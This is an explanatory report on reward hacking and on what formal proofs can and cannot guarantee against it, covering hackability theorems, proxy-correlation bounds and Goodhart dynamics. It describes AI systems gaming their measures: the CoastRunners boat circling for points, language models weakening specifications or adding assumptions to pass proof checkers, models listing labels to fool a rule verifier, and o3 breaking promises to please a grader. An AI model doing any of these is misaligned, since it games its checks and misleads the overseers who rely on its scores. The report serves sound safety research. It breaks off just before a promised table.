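# Reward hacking and the limits of formal verification against it

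## What reward hacking is and what a formal proof establishes

Reward hacking occurs when people optimise a system for a measurable score that stands in for something harder to measure, and the system raises the score while doing worse at the thing itself. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine-checked proof, that a program or other system meets a written statement of what it must do. A proof can cover cases that no test tried, so people often propose formal verification as the remedy for reward hacking. How much it can help depends on what the proof establishes.

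### The boat that circled

The standard example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing anyway, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

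The trained program found an isolated lagoon, where it steered in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had worked. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had made going in circles the optimal behaviour. A better algorithm would presumably have found the lagoon sooner.

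Some vocabulary makes the case easier to generalise. A *policy* is a rule that fixes how a system acts in each situation; for the boat, it takes what is happening in the game and gives a steering command. In *reinforcement learning* the system acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and training then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy π as the total reward it can expect to collect:

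J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for policies with a higher J. The fires and collisions affect J only to the extent that they reduce the points earned.

The designers wanted a well-run race. This was the *true objective*, which usually nobody can fully write down or measure. The score was the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in that the system is optimised to increase. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while doing worse on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if switching between any two available policies never raises the proxy's expected value while lowering that of the true objective. The CoastRunners score does not meet this condition.

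The general idea is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. They also mention an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

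Developers train modern AI systems against many such stand-ins. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. The last of these already causes trouble. Rogero cites an audit from June 2026 in which the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a benchmark of programming tasks. The auditing model judged that in 63 percent of the attempts scored as successes, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

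### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification begins with a *specification*, a precise statement of what a proof will show about the system. Here is a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It computes the absolute value of a whole number, which is the number without any minus sign.

```
method AbsoluteValue(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
  ensures r == n || r == -n
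{
  if n < 0 { r := -n; } else { r := n; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification, which requires that the result r is never negative and equals either n or minus n. The line in braces is the program. The proof has two cases. If n is negative, the program returns minus n, which is positive, so both conditions hold. If n is zero or more, the program returns n, and both conditions hold again. Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs, including those the program will never be run on.

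A test suite could not do that, because it only runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The University of Waterloo's *W13 Review*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a branch that runs only when a hash of the input, a scrambled number computed from it, equals 10. A tester might try a great many inputs without ever running that branch, but a proof has to cover it because it is part of the program text.

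The proof depends on what the specification contains. The beginner's guide to Dafny starts with only the first condition, that the result is never negative, and points out that a program returning 0 for every input also satisfies it. Dafny would correctly certify that this program meets the specification, even though the program does not compute absolute values.

Proving that a program with a loop meets its specification usually requires somebody to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use the example of searching a list for an item x. The specification requires the program to return the position of the first x, or the length of the list if x does not occur. The implementation walks through the list from the start and stops at a match. The invariant is that none of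 the items passed so far equals x. It holds at the start, when the program has passed nothing, and it holds after each step, because the program moves on only after finding that the current item differs from x. So it still holds when the walk ends, and the specification follows. Checking this argument is routine, but finding the right invariant takes work, and Ma and colleagues call it the bottleneck in practice.

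A *certificate* for a claim is a finite piece of evidence that a terminating program can check. It is useful because checking it can be easier than finding it. For example, the pair 83 and 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. Finding the pair may take some time, but anyone can multiply the two numbers. A formal proof is also a certificate, made up of a finite series of steps that each follow from fixed rules.

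A *proof checker* is a program that goes through the steps of a proof and accepts or rejects them. In Lean, a widely used language for writing programs and proofs, a small core called the kernel does this. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small so that people can search for proofs with large, complicated tools without having to trust those tools, since the kernel checks their output. Dafny also does part of the search. The term *formal verifier* covers both a proof checker alone and a procedure that searches for proofs and checks them.

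A formal verifier is *sound* if it certifies only true claims and *complete* if it certifies every true claim. It can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. For many properties of programs, no procedure that always finishes can be both sound and complete, and designers of verifiers generally give up completeness.

The Dafny guide includes an example in which a weak specification leads the verifier to reject a true claim. If the absolute-value program has only the weak specification, Dafny rejects the claim that the absolute value of 3 is 3, even though the program returns 3. This happens because when one piece of a program calls another, Dafny reasons from the specification of the called piece and ignores its code. A rejection can therefore mean either that the claim is false or that the verifier could not find a proof, and according to the guide,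 telling these apart can be difficult. Time limits add to the problem. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* uses the term "prover-limited zone" for tasks where a program passes its tests but no machine-checked verdict arrives within the budget.

Soundness matters more than completeness to someone relying on certificates. An incomplete verifier wastes effort by rejecting some programs that meet their specification. An unsound verifier can certify one that doesn't, so its certificates are not proof that a program meets its specification.

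Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. These definitions may seem reversed from the ones used here, but they describe a tool that looks for errors. If such a tool reports every error, it can be trusted when it reports none, so the two definitions agree.

### Two things called a verifier

The word "verifier" has a second meaning in machine learning, and people often confuse the two. Much current training of language models uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automated check decides whether the model's response to a prompt earns a reward. In mathematics, the check usually compares the final answer with an answer key. In programming, it runs the code against tests. Researchers call this check a verifier. This report uses the term *reward verifier* to distinguish it from a formal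 verifier.

A reward verifier can pass a response that fails the intended task, such as code that works on the tested inputs and breaks on others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call such a response an *accepted error*. Their analysis assumes, for simplicity, that the check never rejects a correct response. The probability p that a response earns the reward is then the sum of two parts:

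p = p(correct) + p(accepted error)

Training increases p, which doesn't show how many of the accepted responses are correct. Suppose a model starts with 50 percent correct responses and 10 percent accepted errors, and ends with 40 percent of each. This is reward hacking, and it looks like progress on the training chart because reward has risen from 60 to 80 percent, even though correctness has fallen by ten percentage points.

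If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the stated theorem holds for every input the theorem covers, not only for a tested sample. This does not show that the theorem was the right one to state. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers under the heading "symbolic verifier". All of them can supply rewards, but the guarantees of one don't carry over to the others. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that training with verifiable rewards effectively eliminates reward hacking because a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". Shortly afterwards they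 warn that if a test suite is not exhaustive, the policy will aggressively exploit the gaps. The warning is correct, so the earlier claim fails for most programming tasks, where tests determine the reward. Requiring the program to compile doesn't close those gaps, since many wrong programs compile.

Studies have measured substantial error rates in reward verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these verifiers. In one, an automated attacker found faulty code that passed the verifier for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Verifiers also commonly reject correct answers. For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

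Training that uses a sound proof checker to assign rewards can still need protection against reward hacking. Ma and colleagues trained language models with a formal verifier that rewarded code accompanied by a proof. They had to guard against models that rewrite the specification until it is trivially true, restrict it to easy inputs, or add an assumption that grants what the proof was supposed to show. If a model weakens the specification, the verifier can correctly find that the program satisfies the new version, but rewarding it is a mistake because the task was to satisfy the original. Ma and colleagues therefore added an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original, looks for added assumptions, and overrides the verifier. With these safeguards and a reward for partial proofs, the share of unseen code-generation problems their system solved on one benchmark rose from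 66.1 to 93.5 percent.

### The claim to be judged

Suppose a developer announces, "This system has been proved not to game its measure." If the proof is only a passed test suite, the word "proved" is wrong. A real proof needs a written statement of what is being proved. But gaming means doing worse on the true objective, which people usually can't write down in full. The theorem will therefore nearly always concern a substitute for that objective, and anyone judging the claim must find out what the substitute is and how good it is.

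1. Can this measure be gamed at all? If no available policy could raise it at the expense of the true objective, there is little left to prove.
2. Does the answer change with further training, or with a more capable system? The proxy may have looked harmless only because nothing had yet pushed hard on it.
3. If gaming has already begun, how would anyone find out, given that the reward verifier pays for accepted errors and correct responses alike?
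4. Does the specification exclude the wrong programs? The function that always returns 0 was easy to spot. In a specification of a hundred lines it would not be.
5. Can the proof checker be trusted, along with the software around it, when the proof comes from a system that may have learned to exploit checks?
6. Is "does not game its measure", or a usable substitute for it, the kind of property that a proof can establish?
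7. Does verification stop working once a system passes some level of capability?
8. Which parts of the system and its surroundings did the proof cover, and what did it assume about the rest?
9. What should happen with the behaviour for which the verifier gives no certificate?

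## Deciding whether a measure can be gamed

Whether a system can game a measure depends on the measure, on the true objective, and on which policies the system could end up with. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy and the true reward are *hackable*, the opposite of unhackable, if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, such that

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

Here J is the true value of a policy and Ĵ is its value under the proxy. Switching to a policy with a higher Ĵ and the same J does not count as gaming the proxy.

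Some proxies pass this test without being useful. A proxy that gives every policy the same value can never rise, so it is unhackable, but a system can learn nothing from it. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward *trivial*. A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective is also unhackable, and they call the two rewards *equivalent*. However, a designer who could write down an equivalent proxy would have little need for one. Designers would like a proxy between these extremes that is simpler than the true objective and still safe to optimise.

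### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues look for such a proxy in a small example. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms, which gives it eight policies. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and a policy's value is the sum for the rooms the robot cleans. The proxy values each clean room at 1.

This proxy rises only when the robot cleans more rooms, so gaming it would mean cleaning more rooms that are together worth less. The most likely case is cleaning the two least valuable rooms, the attic and bedroom, instead of the most valuable one, the kitchen. That doesn't game the proxy here, because the attic and bedroom are together worth 2.5 and the kitchen only 2. If the kitchen were worth 3, the same switch would raise the proxy while lowering the total value from 3 to 2.5.

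| Policy | Proxy | True value if the kitchen is worth 2 | True value if the kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The proxy is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the proxy alone whether it was safe. Its safety depends on whether the kitchen's value is above 2.5.

Leaving rooms out of the proxy gives similarly mixed results. Suppose cleaning each room is worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot then scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter less than any one detail that remains. They found no simple rule that replaces comparing the sets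 of rooms, and with 20 rooms there are more than a million sets.

### Why randomised policies are harder

The proxy that was safe when the kitchen was worth 2 is no longer safe if the robot can also choose rooms at random. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen on 90 percent of days and does nothing on the others. Its expected proxy is 0.9 and its expected true value is 1.8. If it switches to cleaning the attic every day, the proxy rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1.

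The proxy can be gamed because it gives the attic and the kitchen one point each, while the owner prefers the kitchen. Adding a little randomness to the kitchen policy puts it just below the attic policy on the proxy but leaves it well above on true value. The same change works whenever a non-trivial proxy scores two policies equally and the true objective does not.

A policy is *stochastic* if it may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the available policies include all stochastic ones, then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

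The proof rests on *visit counts*. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the number of times it can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ as before. If R(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This works like a shopping bill, with the rewards as prices and the visit counts as quantities. The value is therefore linear in the visit counts, and the rest of the argument is geometry.

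1. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because J is linear, all points with the same true value lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different values are parallel. The same is true of the proxy.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. A small change in any direction leads to another available policy.
3. Suppose the true-value sheet and the proxy sheet through this point are different. Then they cross, and they divide the neighbourhood into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy is higher than at the starting point and the true value is lower. That wedge contains policies, so the pair is hackable.
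4. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same sheets. By linearity this holds everywhere, so any two policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other.
5. Across the sheets, the proxy must rise either in the same direction as the true value or in the opposite one. If the directions are opposite, the pair is hackable. If they are the same, the rewards are equivalent.

Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets still contain a small region in which a policy can be varied in every direction, which is enough for the proof.

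*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same theorem by comparing slopes. Unless the proxy and the true value rise fastest in the same direction at a given policy, some small step from that policy raises the proxy and lowers the true value. The paper extends the result to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, one policy can do better than another in an imperfect simulation and worse in reality. Over large policy sets, such reversals are unavoidable unless the simulator ranks policies exactly as reality does or scores them all equally.

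The size of these reversals is limited. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ, then with γ = 0.9 two policies cannot swap order if they differ by much more than 100δ in both worlds. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 10,000δ. If δ is 0.001, the limit is about 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 when γ = 0.9, and about 10 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. Such a guarantee may be more useful than a yes or no, but it weakens quickly as the system plans further ahead.

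The theorem does not transfer directly to neural networks. A network may have far fewer adjustable parameters than there are situations it can meet, so the policies it can represent need not fill a region of the kind the proof requires. Skalse and colleagues leave the question largely unresolved for such sets of policies, giving one example in which a simplified proxy is safe and another in which it isn't. The argument from slopes still applies to the parameters, though, and it helps distinguish a measure that a system could game from one that it will game. Wherever the proxy and the true reward rise fastest in different directions, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Training that goes straight up the slope of the proxy makes such a change only where the two directions differ by more than a right angle.

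### Why finite sets escape

When the robot had only eight policies, a simplified proxy could be safe. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

We can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. With finitely many policies, there is a first moment when two policies that used to differ in value become tied, and no preference has yet reversed. The reward at that moment is the proxy. In the robot's case, this happens when the kitchen's value reaches exactly 2.5. With infinitely many policies there may be no such moment, because some pairs are so close in value that the slightest change reverses their order.

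*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original theorem by requiring the set to contain at least three policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. Otherwise, every tie appears at the same moment and the resulting proxy is trivial.

The result covers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because there are finitely many of them when the states and actions are finite. But it shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that the one a developer is using is safe. The method for constructing a safe proxy also requires the true reward, which the developer does not have.

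A finite set of policies can also be too small for "unhackable" to mean much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the one optimised for a repaired proxy and a reference policy. "Unhackable" then means only that the repaired proxy ranks those two correctly. It does not cover the policies that training passes through or those that more training would produce, so the strength of a claim that a measure is unhackable depends on which policies it covers.

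### Comparing with a base policy

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it treats the proxy and the true reward alike even though training moves towards a higher proxy. In their example, an agent is learning to wash dishes, and one of its possible policies may solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. That policy's existence is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable, but there is no need to worry that training will miss it. Hackability means that a system could game a measure, but it doesn't show that the system will.

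One way to look for actual gaming is to track both the proxy and an independent assessment of the true value during a training run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a step where the proxy rises and the true value falls as a sign of over-optimisation. It warns that this catches only some cases, because a system may have been exploiting the measure from the start, or may raise the proxy without changing the quality of its work.

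Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking differently in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under familiar behaviour, represented by a *base policy*. For a language model, this could be the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

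In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when everyone drives normally. Trained on the proxy with reinforcement learning, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. The true reward, which is higher when commutes are shorter, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. In the four other settings they tested, including a blood-sugar simulation and the training of a language model, unrestricted optimisation of the proxy also led to a lower true reward than the base policy.

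Their definition also leads to a guarantee. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let χ² stand for the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the new policy visits the same states and actions equally often and grows as the two policies part ways. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

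Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2.25, the true value has risen by at least an eighth of a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true value may have fallen. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for this divergence, the trained policies beat the base policy in all five settings. But they reported results for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a developer usually can't see. To use the bound, a developer also has to estimate r, which requires true rewards for at least a sample of behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this idea by training against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

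The two definitions can disagree about the same run. Suppose the base policy has a true value of 10, and during training the true value rises to 14 and then falls to 11 while the proxy keeps climbing. The fall from 14 to 11 is a reversal under Skalse's definition, but the run is not reward hacking under Laidlaw's, because 11 is still above 10. Skalse's definition suits someone who wants a guarantee before training without assuming anything about how training will go, but it almost always gives the answer "hackable". Laidlaw's suits someone deciding whether to deploy a trained system or keep the old one, though its test is easy to pass when the base policy is poor.

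### When the measure covers only part of the work

Neither definition predicts how much harm a gamed measure will do or where, but economists have a model meant to predict both. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of the policy feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

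Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage. They consider a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not care. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless, that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, and that attention can shift freely between the two tasks. A bonus for punctuality then draws all the attention away from care, and the client gets nothing of value. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the work as the client asks. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this option, because a flat reward is trivial and gives the system nothing to learn from.

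Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. The quality of a system's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy or brevity, and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is less than N. The system divides a limited budget of effort among all N. More effort on a dimension raises its quality, with diminishing returns. The designer gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a weight rᵢ. The system behaves as though it were maximising quality with these *effective weights*:

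- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured dimension

The number λ ranges from 0, where the system would pursue what the designer wants, to 1, where it would pursue only what the evaluation rewards.

Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 compares the resulting division of effort with the one that maximises the designer's objective. An unmeasured dimension never gets more effort than it would under the optimal division, and usually gets less. The total true value is therefore lower than it could be. Effort from a fixed budget shifts away from the unmeasured dimensions because the ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for each of them and larger for every measured dimension.

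They call this ratio the *distortion index* and propose using it to predict gaming before deployment. For example, if human raters reward pleasant answers more than the designer would, user satisfaction has a high index, and the model predicts that the AI will flatter users. A developer can calculate rᵢ from the reward model but must ask experts or users for wᵢ, so the prediction is only as good as their account of what they want.

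For example, suppose quality is the square root of effort, the effort budget is 100 and λ is 0.5. Three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation gives the first a weight of 2 and the second 1.1, and doesn't measure the third. Because of the square root, the system does best by dividing effort in proportion to the square of each dimension's effective weight.

| Dimension | Measured weight | Effective weight | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
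|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 33.3 | 30.6 |
| 3 | none | 0.5 | 33.3 | 6.9 |

Compared with the ideal, the measured score is about 22 percent higher (21.9 against 17.9) and the true value about 7 percent lower (16.1 against 17.3).

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The same case contradicts one of Wang and Huang's results. Their Corollary 1(b) states that a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets more effort than in the ideal. Because the true weights here are all 1, the index equals the effective weight, so dimension 2 has an index of 1.05. But it gets 30.6 units of effort, less than the ideal 33.3. The corollary does not account for competition for the budget. Dimension 1 draws so much effort that the marginal value of effort rises in every dimension, and in this case a dimension needs an index above about 1.096 to gain effort.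 The related claim, that a measured dimension with an index below 1 loses effort, is also false. If the measured weights were 0.9 and 0.1, dimension 1 would have an index of 0.95 and would still receive 62 units.

Proposition 1 still holds, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests, because it compares the system with an ideal that the system may never have been near. Suppose the system spent 90 units on dimension 1 and 5 on each of the others before training. Training then moves it to the division in the table, which raises the measured score from 21.4 to 21.9 and the true value from 14.0 to 16.1. The system still falls short of the ideal, but the true value has risen, so this is not reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the general point that performance below the optimum may still be beneficial. It puts the line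 between benefit and harm at the value people would get if they deployed no agent at all.

The model implies that the measure is hackable in Skalse's sense. The system maximises a blend of the measured score and the true value. Its division of effort does at least as well on that blend as the ideal division but has a lower true value, so its measured score must be higher. If the ideal division is among the available policies, the two form a hackable pair. Whether training moves from the ideal division to the system's depends on where training starts.

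Proposition 2 concerns systems that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, since the system may use it well or badly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero. Suppose a fifth of all pairs interact and evaluators can cover two dimensions per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 dimensions, and evaluators can cover them all. With 100 tools they cover about 18 percent, and with 1,000 tools about 2 percent.

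The counting is right, but Wang and Huang also conclude that gaming grows more severe without limit, and this does not follow. They appeal to Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion increases as coverage falls, and Proposition 1 contains no such result. Take 100 dimensions with square-root production and λ at 0.5 as before. The evaluation covers one dimension, with a true and measured weight of 1, and misses 99 that have a true weight of 0.01 each. Coverage is 1 percent, yet the loss of true value is only about 0.1 percent. In the earlier case coverage was 67 percent and the loss was 7 percent. What matters is how much value lies in the uncovered dimensions. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and checking its work on dimensions that the evaluation ignores, which would be worth doing. (They also conjecture a capability threshold beyond which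 a system degrades the evaluation itself.)

They consider the objection that a single judge could score all of a system's work, including interactions. They reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so K would be 1. This reply is mistaken, because if one number added up all the dimensions with their true weights, a system that maximised it would choose the ideal division. Whether a measure can be gamed depends on which qualities the score responds to and in what proportion, not on how many numbers the evaluator produces.

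Wang and Huang exempt the case in which the evaluation covers every dimension, which they call technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. However, full coverage is not enough to prevent gaming. Suppose the evaluation in the worked case also measured dimension 3, with a weight of 0.5, so that no dimension went unmeasured. The measured score would still end up about 10 percent above its level under the ideal division, and the true value about 4 percent below. Anyone who claims this exemption for a system has to show that the measure includes every quality and weighs them in the same proportions as the true objective.

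## How gaming changes with more optimisation and more capable systems

A measure that looks harmless early in training may not stay harmless. Developers can optimise the same system harder, by training it for longer or letting it move further from its starting policy. They can also build a more capable system, which can find and carry out policies that a weaker one could not. People often treat these changes as one because a long training run usually makes a system more capable, but the evidence on them differs. Harder optimisation against a flawed proxy tends to produce more gaming, while some of the most capable systems game their measures less often than weaker ones.

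### Why optimisation helps before it hurts

Goodhart's law predicts that, in reinforcement learning, the true value will at first rise with the proxy, then peak and fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this using visit counts, which also underlie the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

Suppose a delivery robot has four idle hours a day. A delivery takes two hours and a safety check takes one, and the robot starts out doing two checks a day. The owner values each delivery and each check at 1, but the proxy reward counts only deliveries. Training first fills the idle hours with two extra deliveries. The day is then full, so the robot can add a third extra delivery only by dropping both checks.

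| Stage of training | Extra deliveries (proxy) | Checks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Idle hours filled | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Checks dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The general argument has the same shape.

1. Each policy is again a point given by its visit counts, and together the points fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true value each rise fastest in one fixed direction.
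2. Training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two directions is less than a right angle, the true value rises too.
3. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, because the system has used up some resource or can't take some action any less often. Training then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.
4. The new direction may be more than a right angle away from the one that raises the true value. If so, the true value falls while the proxy goes on rising.

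For the robot, the two directions start 45 degrees apart. The face is the limit set by a full working day. Moving along it means giving up two checks for each extra delivery, which is about 108 degrees from the direction the owner would choose. As training continues and the path meets more faces, the proxy gains less per unit of distance, so true value becomes more likely to fall.

This account also gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is at most θ. If the next step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, then in the worst case it makes an angle of φ + θ with the true one, and it could lower the true value if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Written in terms of the proxy, the developer should stop before the first step for which

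proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of proxy gain)

With θ at 45 degrees, sin θ is about 0.71. While the robot fills idle hours, it gains one delivery per unit of distance, which is its steepest rate and above 0.71, so training continues. Dropping two checks for one delivery yields only about 0.45 deliveries per unit, which is below 0.71, so the developer stops at the peak.

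The rule can stop too soon, because it guards against a loss under every true objective within the angle θ. Suppose the checks annoyed customers and the owner valued each at −1. The angle would again be 45 degrees and the rule would stop at the same point, but the last step would have raised the true value by 3.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids for an agent to cross. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell. Nearly all of these proxies were hackable in Skalse's sense, so gaming was possible far more often than this rise and fall occurred. The percentage depends on the blends the researchers chose and is not an estimate for real systems.

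The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It also needs a correct bound on θ. If the bound is too small, the system may game the proxy as badly as it would without the rule. To estimate θ, a developer needs some way to judge true reward, as they do to estimate the correlation r in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee.

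In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as they optimised language models harder against a learned reward model, performance on the true objective first rose and then fell. The fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data. In the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested hand-written flawed proxies and found that most led to reward hacking. They also found that a more capable agent sometimes abruptly changed its behaviour and did much worse on the true objective.

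### Language models trained for longer

More recently, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models trained with reward verifiers. The models received descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and had to give a rule that explained the labels. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models just listed each train's label, in effect answering "train 0 is eastbound". A reward verifier that only compares the answer with the given labels accepts such a list.

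To catch these accepted errors, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

They then trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one was rewarded using the original check and the other using the check with renamed trains. In the copy trained with the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The gap stayed near zero in the other copy, which is good evidence that the flawed check caused the gaming. However, the stricter score did not fall, so the run reproduced the divergence between the proxy and the true objective but not the decline that usually follows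 in the theory.

Two released models provide weaker evidence of the same trend. OLMo-3 32B produced no such lists in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same set-up but longer reinforcement learning, produced 13. Helff and colleagues write in general terms that models trained with verifiable rewards show this behaviour, but two of the OLMo models trained that way did not.

Longer training can also change what a system responds to. A model that pursues the task and one that pursues the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores it, behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They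 trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Point in the run | Broke the promise when documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke it when documents had the grader rewarding honesty | Difference |
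|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late model had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early model did. Someone who tested it only with such a grader would conclude that training had improved it.

Across 14 coding evaluations, o3's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during its training run, though unevenly. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers. The run also made o3 more capable, so the result can't be attributed to optimisation alone. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

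### How often more capable systems game their measures

The pattern is less regular across models of different sizes. These are Helff and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. A shortcut is an answer that passes the original check but fails the check with renamed trains.

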